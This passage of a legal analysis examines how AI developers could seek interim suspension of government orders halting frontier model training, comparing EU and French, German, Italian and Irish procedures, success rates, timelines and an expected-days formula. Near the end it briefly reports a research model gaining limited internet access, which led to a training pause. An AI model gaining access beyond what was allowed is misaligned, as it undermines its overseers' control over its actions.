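The scope of EU law is a more serious obstacle. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and the AI Act excludes most training before release, so the developer would need another link to EU law. In *Pfleger* (2014), a case about gambling machines in Austria, the Court of Justice held that a state must respect the Charter when it justifies a restriction on a treaty freedom. The ban on supply would clearly restrict such a freedom, since it prevents sales to customers in other member states. The stop on training might also do so if, for example, the developer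 had a parent company in another member state. If the owners, staff and data centre were all in one country, the stop might fall outside EU law, and the developer would have to rely on its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

*Ati-19* also sets no deadline. A judge who examined the halt thoroughly and ruled on day 80 would comply with *Ati-19*, though the developer could argue under *Unibet* that such a slow procedure makes interim protection practically impossible.

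Even where judges have a formal power to examine lawfulness, it may make little difference. Povylius (2025), in *Interim Protection in the European Union Courts and Lithuanian Administrative Courts*, finds that Lithuanian judges almost always accept the applicant's prima facie case in a few standard phrases, and that most applications then fail for lack of urgency. He found no sign that a stronger case on legality made urgency easier to prove. A manifestly unlawful halt could therefore remain in force in Lithuania too, even though the judge had the power to examine its lawfulness. Povylius wrote before *Ati-19*, and a Lithuanian developer could now cite that judgment to ask the court to examine lawfulness more closely.

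Judges in France, Germany, Italy and Ireland can already consider whether a halt is lawful when they decide on interim relief. *Ati-19* would matter most in those countries if a government passed an AI emergency law that let judges consider only harm.

### France: two procedures and a 48-hour target

In France, suing does not in itself suspend an administrative decision (*Code de justice administrative*, Article L. 4, Legifrance). A developer would have two main ways to ask for suspension, and could use both at once if it filed separate applications. An experienced judge normally decides alone after an informal oral hearing, but since 2016 a court has been able to assign three judges to a difficult case.

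The ordinary procedure is the *référé-suspension*. The developer must also have brought an action for annulment. It must show urgency and raise an argument that creates "serious doubt" about the legality of the halt.

According to Puigserver (2017), in *Les procédures d'urgence devant le juge administratif français*, French judges treat a case as urgent only if the decision harms the applicant's situation, or a public interest, seriously and immediately enough to justify acting before judgment. Since 2001 the harm may be purely financial, even if money could repair it later. Until a reform in 2000, French law required consequences that were difficult to repair, much as the EU courts still do. Puigserver, a member of the Conseil d'État (the Council of State, France's highest administrative court), says the old procedure was so restrictive that litigants turned to the civil courts instead.

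This change would help the rich developer most. Its bills for idle chips would almost certainly fail the test in Luxembourg but could count as urgent harm in Paris. However, French judges weigh the public interest in immediate enforcement when they assess urgency, so a credible risk of cyberattacks could still defeat the application at that stage. They presume urgency for some decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deporting a foreigner or dissolving an organisation, but a temporary halt is not similar enough for a developer to count on the presumption.

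Puigserver puts the usual time for a decision at about eight days. The Conseil d'État's *Les procédures d'urgence ou référés*, a leaflet for the public, gives a range of 48 hours to a month or more. A dispute over test results would probably fall towards the slower end of that range.

The faster procedure is the *référé-liberté*, which does not require an action for annulment. By law, the judge must rule within 48 hours. The applicant must show a serious and "manifestly illegal" infringement of a fundamental freedom, and enough urgency to require the judge to act within about that time. French judges recognise the freedom to run a business as fundamental. A developer could show manifest illegality if the authority plainly had no power to order the halt, but could hardly do so by disputing the science.

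### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

The closest French case arose from riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, in May 2024. On 14 May the Prime Minister ordered a block on TikTok there because rioters were using it. Two associations and several individuals used the *référé-liberté* to ask the Conseil d'État to suspend the block, filing the first applications on 17 May. The judge held a hearing on 21 May, accepted further written arguments until noon the next day and ruled on 23 May. Six days from first application to ruling is very fast for a court, but it shows that the 48 hours set for a ruling is only a target.

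In the Conseil d'État's *Association « La Quadrature du Net » et autres* (2024), the judge refused interim relief for lack of urgency and did not decide whether the block was lawful. The applicants had argued that such a serious infringement of free expression was enough to establish urgency. The judge held that they also had to show particular circumstances that made immediate relief necessary for them, and that they had not done so. The block affected only one social network, and the government had promised to lift it as soon as the unrest ended. Six people had died and more than 170 had been injured in the unrest, and the government said that the block had helped to reduce tensions.

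La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* criticises the judge for relying on the government's promise. The digital rights association, one of the applicants, says that access did not return until more than 24 hours after the state of emergency ended. The Prime Minister lifted the block on 29 May.

The associations won the main action on 1 April 2025. In *Ligue des droits de l'homme, La Quadrature du Net* (2025), the Conseil d'État held that in exceptional circumstances a government may block an online service even if no statute provides for this. The measure must be indispensable. A complete block must also be provisional, and is lawful only while no less restrictive technical solution is available and for no longer than the government needs to find one and put it in place. The Prime Minister could have ordered a provisional block of TikTok, but he imposed a total one for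 as long as the unrest lasted, regardless of whether milder measures, such as disabling some of its functions, were possible. The court annulled his decision ten months after the block had ended.

A French government without a suitable statute could rely on this judgment to defend a halt. It would have to show that it could not deal with the danger under ordinary law, which is much harder when the evidence is a disputed laboratory test than when there are armed riots. The 90-day limit would answer the complaint that the measure was open-ended. But the developer could argue that the authority did not need 90 days to arrange something milder, such as training on isolated machines, and that argument might well create serious doubt about the halt's legality in a *référé-suspension*.

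The developer could use its accounts and contracts to show urgency, whereas the associations had relied on the infringement alone. The government would answer, as it did over TikTok, that the measure was limited and temporary. If the judge again refused without considering lawfulness, the developer could cite *Ati-19*, which came just over 13 months after the TikTok refusal. It is unclear whether that would help. The Court of Justice condemned rules that exclude any possibility of examining lawfulness, and French law does not exclude it. But the Court also called the examination necessary, which suggests that a judge should at least look at the main arguments before refusing.

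### Germany: a forecast of the main action

A German authority would declare the halt immediately enforceable and would normally have to explain in writing why the halt could not wait. The developer would then apply under section 80(5) of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. Durner explains in *Vorläufiger und vorbeugender Rechtsschutz* that this provision lets a court restore the suspensive effect that a legal challenge ordinarily has.

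The court compares the developer's interest in suspension with the public interest in immediate enforcement. According to a teaching outline by Markard, it first considers whether the main action is likely to succeed. If the halt appears unlawful, the court will normally suspend it, because the public has no interest in enforcing an unlawful order. If the halt appears lawful, the court usually leaves it in place, provided there is a real need to act at once. If the outcome is open, the court weighs the consequences of suspending the halt against those of leaving it in place.

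A developer need not prove irreparable harm, so even a rich company could win on its legal arguments alone. Its best argument would be that the general clause in police law cannot authorise a three-month halt to a large industrial project. If the court found this question open, it would consider the consequences, and the danger of cyberattacks would weigh heavily.

German authorities have ordered a three-month halt on safety grounds before, when they told operators to shut down the country's oldest nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The energy company RWE sued over its Biblis plant in Hesse. The lawsuit automatically suspended the order, because the Hessian ministry had not declared the order immediately enforceable, but RWE kept the plant closed. In February 2013 the higher administrative court in Kassel held that the shutdown had been unlawful, partly because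 the ministry had not heard RWE first.

E.ON, another operator, did not challenge its shutdown in time and later claimed about EUR 380 million in damages. In 2016 a court in Hanover dismissed the claim, largely because E.ON could have prevented the loss by suing. A developer in Germany should therefore apply for suspension, even if it expects to lose, to protect a later claim for damages.

Section 80(5) sets no deadline for the court's decision. Courts decide some cases, such as bans on demonstrations, within hours, but a technical dispute with long expert reports could take several weeks. While it considers the application, the court can provisionally suspend the halt by issuing a *Hängebeschluss* ("hanging order"). A judge would be reluctant to issue one if the authority had presented credible evidence of danger, for the same reasons as a judge in Luxembourg.

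If the administrative courts refused relief, the developer could go to the Federal Constitutional Court, which would normally expect it to have appealed first. That court leaves the merits aside unless the complaint is inadmissible or clearly unfounded. It weighs the consequences of refusing relief to a developer whose complaint later succeeds against those of granting relief to one whose complaint later fails. This resembles the balance of interests in Luxembourg, but without the merits the developer would lose its strongest argument, that the halt has a weak legal basis. Leaving out the merits probably does not conflict with *Ati-19*, since the administrative courts would already have examined them. The constitutional route helped the banana importer T. Port, but that company was facing bankruptcy.

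### Italy: one judge first, then the panel

In Italy the developer would go to a regional administrative court. A panel of judges can order whatever interim measure seems most suitable if the applicant faces serious and irreparable harm before judgment. The panel must also explain why, after a summary examination, it expects the main action to succeed. The wording on harm resembles the EU test, so a rich developer would find it harder to get relief than in France or Germany.

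The panel considers the application at its first sitting at least 20 days after the developer has served it on the authority. Before then, the president of the court can issue a decree alone if the case is too grave and urgent to wait. The president may speak to the parties informally, but can rule without a hearing. The decree lasts until the panel sits. In an exceptional case, the developer can ask for a decree before filing a main action, which the EU courts do not allow.

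A president could issue a decree within a day or two. The start-up that was about to run out of money might get one allowing it to keep the weights or run safety tests. Few presidents would restart a dangerous training run after reading only one side's papers, when the panel will sit in about three weeks. At that sitting the panel may also fix an early date for the main hearing or, if the file is complete, decide the whole case in a short judgment. A final judgment in the first month would be more useful to a developer than a suspension.

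Italy has more experience than other member states of emergency orders against AI services. Its data protection authority, the Garante, issued four well-known ones between 2023 and 2025:

| Date | Service | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika, a companion chatbot | The authority set conditions for its return, and in 2025 fined the developer EUR 5 million |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy, then restored it after four weeks with changes |
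| January 2025 | DeepSeek's chatbot | The authority opened an investigation |
| October 2025 | Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images | The authority opened an investigation |

The Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The order did not stop anyone from training a model elsewhere on other data. Companies challenge the Garante's orders in the ordinary civil courts, where a judge can suspend an order for serious and specific reasons after hearing the parties, or immediately by decree if grave and irreparable harm is imminent.

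No Italian court appears to have suspended any of the four orders. OpenAI negotiated with the Garante instead. The Garante told it on 11 April 2023 what it had to change, and ChatGPT was back on 28 April. A court might not have ruled much sooner, and negotiating also avoided the risk of losing in court.

OpenAI went to court over the EUR 15 million fine that the Garante announced in December 2024 over ChatGPT. The civil court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provided security, and reportedly annulled it a year later. The suspension is weak evidence of how a court would treat a halt, because a deposit would not reduce the danger that the halt was meant to address.

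### Ireland: the Okunade test

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so an Irish judge might well hear the first case about a halt. In the leading Irish judgment, *Okunade* (2012), a Nigerian woman and her four-year-old Irish-born son tried to stop their deportation until the courts had considered their case. The High Court refused an injunction, but the Supreme Court granted one and set out a test for suspending official decisions.

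The judge first asks whether the applicant has an arguable case, which is a low threshold, and then looks for the course that carries the least risk of injustice. The judge must give weight to the orderly enforcement of decisions that appear valid, the public interest in the particular scheme, and any special danger on the facts of the case. The judge weighs these against the consequences for the applicant of obeying an order that may turn out to be unlawful, and also asks whether damages would be an adequate remedy. The strength of the case can count too, but usually only where the judge can assess it without resolving disputed facts.

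The question about damages would help a developer, since Irish law does not normally compensate a company merely because an official decision was unlawful, and the developer may never recover the money it loses. An Irish judge can take this into account, whereas in *Euroalliages* the Court of Justice held that doubts about a damages claim do not make a loss irreparable. The limit on assessing the strength of the case would still let a judge consider from the documents whether the authority had the power to order the halt, but the judge would probably not choose between two sets of experts.

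Irish law sets no deadline for the decision. In an urgent case, the High Court can hear the developer alone and grant a provisional order the same day, which usually lasts a few days, until the authority can attend. The court may require the developer to promise to compensate for any loss the order causes if the developer later loses the case.

In the Irish proceedings over Grok, the regulator was the one asking for urgent relief. Under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the Data Protection Commission can apply to the High Court for an order suspending the processing of personal data where it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It first used this power in early August 2024, over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. On 8 August, X undertook not to use the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The court closed the case on 4 September after X agreed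 to make that undertaking permanent.

The High Court never ruled on whether the training was lawful or on what test applied. The case still shows that a regulator can halt part of an AI training project within days without issuing an order of its own. If Ireland used the same procedure for dangerous AI, the developer could lawfully continue until the authority proved its case to a judge, and would need a suspension only if the authority won.

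When an Irish authority issues the order, the company has to apply to the court for a suspension. In May 2025 the Data Protection Commission told TikTok to stop sending European users' data to China and gave it a period to comply. TikTok appealed, and late that year the High Court suspended the order during the appeal. The suspension is encouraging for rich developers, because TikTok relied mainly on cost and disruption, which judges in Luxembourg tend to treat as financial harm. But the transfers had gone on for years, and nobody alleged an immediate danger to life or to essential services.

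### The fastest answer and the most searching one

The four systems also differ in what a developer can obtain before the full hearing and in how it can appeal.

| Country | Earliest provisional order | Decision after both sides have argued | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Rarely needed, because the hearing comes quickly | *Référé-liberté*: target of 48 hours. *Référé-suspension*: about eight days, sometimes a month or more | Within 15 days, to the Conseil d'État |
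| Germany | At the court's discretion | No deadline | Within two weeks, to the higher administrative court |
| Italy | Decree, possibly within a day or two | First sitting at least 20 days after service | Within 30 days of service of the order, to the Council of State in Rome |
| Ireland | Possibly the same day | No deadline | To the Court of Appeal |

On appeal in a *référé-liberté*, the Conseil d'État reconsiders the case and in principle rules within 48 hours, according to AP-HP's guide for Paris's public hospitals, *L'appel devant le Conseil d'Etat dans le cadre d'un référé liberté* (2024). In a *référé-suspension*, it hears only points of law and, as Puigserver explains, corrects only manifest errors. If a developer lost a *référé-suspension* because the judge believed the government's experts, it would have little chance of changing that on appeal. It would do better to return to the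 same judge with new evidence, which French law allows.

French courts would probably give the fastest lasting decision. An Italian court president or an Irish judge might act sooner, but the order would last only for the days or weeks until the other side had been heard. A French judge hears both sides within days, and a suspension then continues until judgment. But a judge with a week to decide may prefer to refuse relief for lack of urgency rather than settle a hard question about the state's powers.

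German courts would probably review the order most thoroughly. They start with its legality, usually on a full written record, and the higher court can re-examine both the facts and the law on the points the developer raises. A developer with a strong legal argument and ample funds would therefore prefer a German court, if the ruling came early enough in the 90 days. The start-up might prefer France, where it could get a decision before its money ran out.

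Neither company can choose its court once the order has arrived, because a national order normally has to be challenged in the courts of the state that issued it. A developer makes that choice earlier, when it decides where to put its headquarters and data centre, and few companies are likely to base that decision on interim relief.

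## How many days a developer could win back

A developer that asks the General Court for a suspension is unlikely to get one. The court concluded 39 applications for interim measures in 2025 and granted one. In 2024 it granted 3 of 42. Over the two years, it granted 4 of 81 applications (about 5%), dismissed 62 and closed 15 without a ruling.

Applicants did better in the two preceding years. The General Court granted 6 of 40 applications in 2023 and 4 of 37 in 2022. Over all four years, it granted 14 of 158, or about 9%. Older figures vary even more. Barbier de La Serre reports that the President granted 2 of 52 applications in 2011, but about 20% of applications in competition cases, excluding state aid, from mid-1999 to January 2013.

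The subject of the case makes a large difference. From 2023 to 2025, all ten successes came in five fields.

| Subject | Applications concluded, 2023–2025 | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 17 | 4 |
| Public procurement | 23 | 2 |
| Competition | 7 | 2 |
| Access to documents | 8 | 1 |
| Digital markets and services | 5 | 1 |
| Public health | 21 | 0 |
| All other subjects | 40 | 0 |

The two fields closest to an AI halt are digital markets and public health. In 2024 and 2025, none of the 4 applications on digital markets and services or the 10 on public health succeeded. The only successful digital application was Amazon's in 2023, and the Court of Justice later reversed that decision. The health sample is too small to show that such applications are hopeless. The court dismissed 19 of the 21 health applications and closed 2. If each had a 15% chance of success, 19 refusals in a row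 would happen about one time in 20.

None of these cases was about an AI halt, so the rates are only a starting point. Many of the applicants were losing bidders or people under sanctions. A halted developer's argument that the authority lacked the power to act is stronger than most, but the developer would also be asking a judge to let it resume work that an authority considers dangerous, which few of the successful applicants did.

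Some companies gained time in cases that the court closed without a ruling, although the statistics would not show these as successes. Barbier de La Serre describes how, in the merger cases *Schneider* and *Tetra Laval*, the President persuaded the Commission to extend a deadline in exchange for the company withdrawing its application. A developer might gain a few days in the same way, for instance if the Commission agreed to bring forward its review of the halt.

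### How long the judges take

A short halt can expire before the judge rules, so the speed of the procedure matters as much as the odds of winning. The table counts days from the date of the application.

| Case | Application | Provisional suspension | Order on the application | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IMS Health* | 6 August 2001 | Day 4 | Day 81, granted | Upheld in 2002 |
| *RT France* | March 2022 | None | 30 March 2022, refused | – |
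| *Amazon* | 6 July 2023 | Day 22 | Day 83, granted in part | Lodged on day 110, suspension set aside on day 265 |
| *ByteDance* | 20 November 2023 | None | Day 81, refused | – |
| *equensWorldline* | 31 July 2025 | Unclear | Day 83, refused | – |
| *Poland v Council* | 10 May 2026 | None reported | Day 142, refused | Not possible |

The date of ByteDance's application comes from LexBlog, and the date of the refusal comes from a press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Règlement sur les marchés numériques* (2024). Four of the six orders took between 81 and 83 days, although the earliest and latest are almost 25 years apart. At that pace, a 90-day halt would be nearly over by the time the President ruled.

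*RT France* shows that the President can act much faster, since he ruled in the same month that the Council imposed the ban. A halt to AI training would be at least as urgent, but a challenge to it would probably involve more technical evidence than a challenge to a ban on a television channel.

*Poland v Council* took much longer. In January 2026 the Council authorised the provisional application of a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, and the agreement began to apply on 1 May. Poland sued nine days later and asked for suspension. It argued that imports grown with chemicals banned in the EU would endanger health and the environment, and that cheap food would ruin European farmers.

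The Vice-President of the Court of Justice refused Poland's application on 29 September for lack of urgency. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application* (2026), he held that the possible illegality of the Council's decision could not by itself prove serious and irreparable harm. Mercosur products could already enter the EU before the decision, under similar safety rules, and the EU could still block dangerous ones. Poland had given no specific figures showing that farms would have to close, and it had ignored other market influences, such as energy and fertiliser prices.

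A government that challenged an AI halt under Article 122 would use the same procedure. If the procedure took 142 days, a 90-day halt would have ended 52 days before the order. The case also suggests that a government would need detailed evidence from the companies it wanted to help, which would take time to collect.

The time before an application is filed adds to the delay. Amazon applied 72 days after the Commission designated its store, and ByteDance 76 days after its own designation. Both could wait because their new duties did not apply immediately. A developer under an immediate halt would lose training time for as long as its lawyers took to draft the application.

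### What Amazon gained

A suspension can last longer than the time it wins back, as Amazon's case shows. The provisional suspension began on 28 July 2023, but the Court of Justice notes that the duties under the Digital Services Act applied only from four months after Amazon received its designation. If Amazon received it on 25 April, the day the Commission adopted it, the duties would have begun on 25 August, so the first four weeks of the suspension won back no days.

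After that, Amazon gained about 215 days in which it did not have to publish its advertising register. It also gained about 33 days before it had to let customers switch off personalised recommendations, because the provisional suspension covered the whole designation and the General Court did not refuse relief on recommendations until 27 September.

For a halted developer, a provisional suspension could likewise be worth more than the final order, though it would be much harder to get.

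### Times in national courts

National courts can be much faster. The Conseil d'État ruled on the TikTok block in New Caledonia after six days, and an ordinary French suspension request usually takes about eight days. Even T. Port's case, which went through three German courts, took only 63 days from the first refusal.

TikTok in Ireland and OpenAI in Rome waited months for courts to suspend the decisions against them. Neither company faced an immediate halt of its main activity, so these cases are not a good guide to how quickly a court would decide an emergency application.

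### A formula for the expected gain

The odds and the durations can be combined in one estimate. Count days from the moment the developer receives the halt, so that the time spent preparing the application is included, and let:

- *H* be the length of the halt in days;
- *s* be the day on which a judge might grant a provisional suspension, and *a* the probability that this happens;
- *t* be the day of the order on the application, and *p* the overall probability that it suspends the halt.

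The expected number of days won back is then:

**a × (min(t, H) − s) + p × (H − t)**

A negative bracket counts as zero. The formula uses min(*t*, *H*), the smaller of the two, because a provisional suspension ends when the judge rules or when the halt expires, whichever comes first. The formula adds the days before the order to the days after it. It remains correct if a judge who grants a provisional suspension is more likely to grant the application later, because *p* already covers applicants with and without a provisional suspension.

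For the Luxembourg route, the estimate uses 7 for *s*, 75 for *t*, 2% for *a* and 5% for *p*. The value of *p* matches the success rate for 2024 and 2025. It may be too high, because safety measures are hard to suspend, or too low, because the legal basis for stopping training is weak. The other three values are assumptions. Day 75 is slightly optimistic given the record, because it leaves no time for drafting unless the President works faster than usual. Day 7 allows three days for drafting and four for the judge, as in *IMS Health*.

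*a* is the least certain value, because the court publishes no figures on provisional suspensions. Barbier de La Serre writes that the President has used them in a number of cases, sometimes within hours of the challenge, and that one suspension of a fine lasted more than 18 months. Delaying a fine endangers nobody, however, and a judge would be reluctant to restart a training run in the first week, so *a* is set at 2%.

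For the 90-day order, the calculation is:

0.02 × (75 − 7) + 0.05 × (90 − 75) = 1.36 + 0.75 = 2.11 days

The next table gives the same calculation for three lengths of halt, together with what the developer would gain if it actually obtained relief.

| | 14-day halt | 90-day halt | 365-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected days won back | 0.1 | 2.1 | 15.9 |
| Share of the halt | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Days won if only the provisional suspension is granted | 7 | 68 | 68 |
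| Days won if only the final application is granted | 0 | 15 | 290 |
| Days won if both are granted | 7 | 83 | 358 |

With these assumptions, a developer under a 90-day halt would most probably win back nothing, and one that did win back time would gain between 15 and 83 days. The average is two days, although no developer would win back that amount. A company can use the average to decide whether to apply, but when planning its training schedule it should assume that the halt will run its full length.

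If the halt had no end date, a suspension would normally last until judgment, so the date of the judgment replaces *H*. According to the General Court, judgments in the category that includes most challenges to regulators took an average of 23.4 months (about 710 days) in 2025, counting a series of 404 near-identical pension cases as one. With that figure, the expected gain rises to about 33 days.

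An expedited main action would reduce that gain. IEU Monitoring's *Digital Markets Act* (2024) reports that ByteDance's expedited case took eight months. If the judgment came in that time, the expected gain from interim relief would fall to about 10 days. A developer that won would still be better off, since annulment would end the halt much sooner.

### Changing the assumptions

The estimates depend on four uncertain numbers, so it helps to change them one at a time.

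| Assumption changed | 14-day halt | 90-day halt | 365-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.1 | 15.9 |
| No chance of a provisional suspension (*a* = 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 14.5 |
| Better chance of a provisional suspension (*a* = 10%) | 0.7 | 7.6 | 21.3 |
| Later provisional suspension, as in *Amazon* (*s* = 22) | 0 | 1.8 | 15.6 |
| Rich developer (*p* = 1%) | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Start-up facing insolvency (*p* = 15%) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 44.9 |
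| Faster order (*t* = 40) | 0.1 | 3.2 | 16.9 |
| Slower order, as in *Poland v Council* (*t* = 142) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 13.9 |

The probabilities for the two kinds of developer are rough guesses based on how each would probably fare on urgency and the balance of interests.

Under a 90-day halt, the expected gain stays below eight days in every row and depends most on the chance of a provisional suspension. Each additional percentage point in that chance adds about 0.7 days. A percentage point in the chance of success on the final application adds only 0.15 days, because so little of the halt remains by then. Under a year-long halt, a point on the final application adds 2.9 days, while a point on the provisional suspension still adds 0.7. The two add the same amount when the halt lasts 143 days.

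If the halt is short, the developer's lawyers should concentrate on asking for relief before the Commission has replied, and on conditions that might reassure a judge in the first week. They can take longer to assemble accounts and expert reports if the halt lasts a year, because better evidence is then worth more than a few days saved.

### The same halt before a fast national court

Now suppose a national authority issues the order and the case goes to a fast court, such as a French one. Assume the developer files within two days and the judge rules on day 10. A provisional suspension on day 3 again has a probability of 2%.

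The chance of success is harder to estimate, because there are no comparable national statistics for such halts. It should be somewhat higher than in Luxembourg, since French judges can treat purely financial harm as urgent and German judges look at legality first. The table therefore shows the effects of speed and better odds separately.

| Route | 14-day halt | 90-day halt | 365-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|
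| Luxembourg, order on day 75, 5% chance | 0.1 | 2.1 | 15.9 |
| National court, order on day 10, 5% chance | 0.3 | 4.1 | 17.9 |
| National court, order on day 10, 10% chance | 0.5 | 8.1 | 35.6 |
| National court, order on day 30, 10% chance | 0.2 | 6.5 | 34.0 |

With the same odds of winning, a faster ruling doubles the number of days a developer can expect to recover under a 90-day halt, but adds only two days under a year-long one. Better odds raise the expected gain in both cases. A developer that won on day 10 of a 90-day halt would recover 80 days, compared with 15 if it won in Luxembourg on day 75.

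The estimates for a national court also apply when the national halt order rests on an EU regulation, but the *Zuckerfabrik* and *Atlanta* conditions would then lower the chance of success. With a 5% chance of success and relief granted on day 30, the expected gain under a 90-day halt would be about 3.5 days.

### What reduces the gain further

An authority that wanted to avoid judicial review could issue three consecutive 30-day orders instead of one lasting 90 days. In Luxembourg, each order would normally expire before the President ruled, so only a provisional suspension could help. The developer's expected gain would fall from 2.1 days to about 1.4. The developer would also have to request suspension of each new order, although the judge would already know the file and could rule faster on the second application. If the Commission had no new evidence, its repeated orders might make a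 judge more willing to grant a suspension immediately.

A suspension protects the developer only against the order the judge examined, so the authority can issue a new one with better reasons. Suppose a German court suspends a national halt on day 20 because the authority never heard the developer. If the authority then holds a hearing and issues a properly reasoned order two weeks later, the developer wins back 14 days instead of the remaining 70. A suspension would last longer if it were based on the authority's lack of power to order the halt, because the authority could not fix that with a better decision. A developer with several good arguments should therefore want the judge to rely on lack of power, even if the missing hearing is easier to prove.

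**Reversal on appeal.** The Court of Justice set aside Amazon's suspension 182 days after the President granted it. A reversal at that speed would come too late to affect a 90-day halt, but it could remove much of the gain from a longer one. If the President suspended a year-long halt on day 75 and the Commission won its appeal 182 days later, the developer would keep 182 days instead of 290. If half of all suspensions were reversed this way, the expected gain would fall from about 16 days to 13.

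General figures on appeals suggest that half is pessimistic. In 2023 the Court of Justice completed appeals against 201 General Court decisions and set aside 37 of those decisions in whole or in part, according to the General Court. But that figure covers every kind of case, and the Commission would have a particular reason to appeal against the suspension of a safety measure. National courts can reverse each other much faster, as in *Factortame*, where the Court of Appeal in London overturned the interim relief after 12 days.

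**Restart time.** Engineers may need several days to reassemble the computers, load the saved weights and check that training is stable. This leaves fewer productive days while the halt is suspended, but it does not always reduce the developer's real gain, because the engineers would have to do the same work after the halt expired. If they start on day 75 instead of day 90, the model will still be ready 15 days earlier.

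Restart time becomes a significant loss when the court's suspension of the halt ends early. If engineers need five days to restart the run and a higher court restores the halt after 12, the developer gets seven days of training and must restart again later. A company that expected such a reversal might reasonably leave the run stopped. A developer would also lose time if it had sublet its chips during the halt and could not get them back immediately. Keeping the chips ready costs money, so a developer with a weak application would probably do better to use them for other work.

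### How recent stops compare

Two stops in 2026 were much shorter than the halt in the hypothetical case. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). The measure concerned the supply of finished models, so it resembles the ban on supply more than the stop on training.

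OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. No authority had ordered the pause, so there was no decision for a court to suspend.

If the Commission had imposed stops of these lengths, a developer could have expected to win back about 0.2 days of the 19-day stop and less than 0.1 days of the 11-day one, under the Luxembourg assumptions. Both stops would have ended more than 50 days before the President's likely order. Even if a French court had ruled on day 10, the developer could have recovered at most nine days of the longer stop and one day of the shorter.

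Negotiation, which brought ChatGPT back to Italy in 2023, might have won back more days than interim relief. If a developer could satisfy the authority by day 40 of a 90-day halt, it would win back 50 days. Even a 5% chance of such an agreement would give an expected gain of 2.5 days, more than the expected gain from interim relief in Luxembourg. The developer can negotiate while its application is pending, and the application gives the authority a reason to discuss milder terms. But the developer must be careful what it concedes, because an offer that admits the danger would help the Commission in court.

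### What a day is worth

A developer loses money each day it pays for chips it cannot use. At the EUR 2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, a rich developer with 100,000 idle chips loses EUR 4.8 million a day, so an expected gain of 1.5 days is worth about EUR 7 million. A start-up with 4,000 idle chips loses EUR 192,000 a day, so an expected gain of 3.6 days is worth about EUR 700,000. These figures are too high if the chips can do other work. Even so, a rich developer might apply despite a 1% chance of success, partly because preparing the application should cost far less than EUR 7 million.

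For the start-up, the timing of the suspension can matter more than the number of days it wins back. Suppose its investors will pay only if the model passes a test by day 120, and the run needs another 50 days. Training must then resume by day 70. A suspension on day 75 would win back 15 days but come too late to save the company, whereas one on day 10 would leave plenty of time. A start-up in this position should tell the judge the last date on which relief would still help.

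Time also has competitive value. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

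At that pace, the horizon grows by about 0.6% a day and 77% in 90 days, so the leading model's horizon would rise from 27 hours to about 48 during the halt. If a court suspended the halt on day 75, the developer would win back the last 15 days, when the horizon would grow by about 10%. If the court suspended it on day 10, the developer would win back 80 days, or growth of about 66%.

These percentages overstate how much the halt would harm this developer. The developer could continue its research and train other models, and some of what it learned would improve the halted model later. In addition, METR measures ability on tasks, which does not translate directly into sales.

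The delay may matter much less to the public than to the company. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. If the effect scales with the length of the delay, a 90-day halt of a similar run would postpone them by about 4 to 6 days, and ending it 15 days early would cancel roughly one day of that. This extrapolation is crude because the effect depends on which company stops and what it does in the meantime.

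A developer would cite the estimate when the judge weighed the interests, arguing that the halt sets it back three months and gives the public less than an extra week. That argument would be strong if the Commission defended the halt mainly as a way to give everyone more time, but much weaker if the Commission feared that someone would steal or misuse this particular model, because the estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities appear anywhere.
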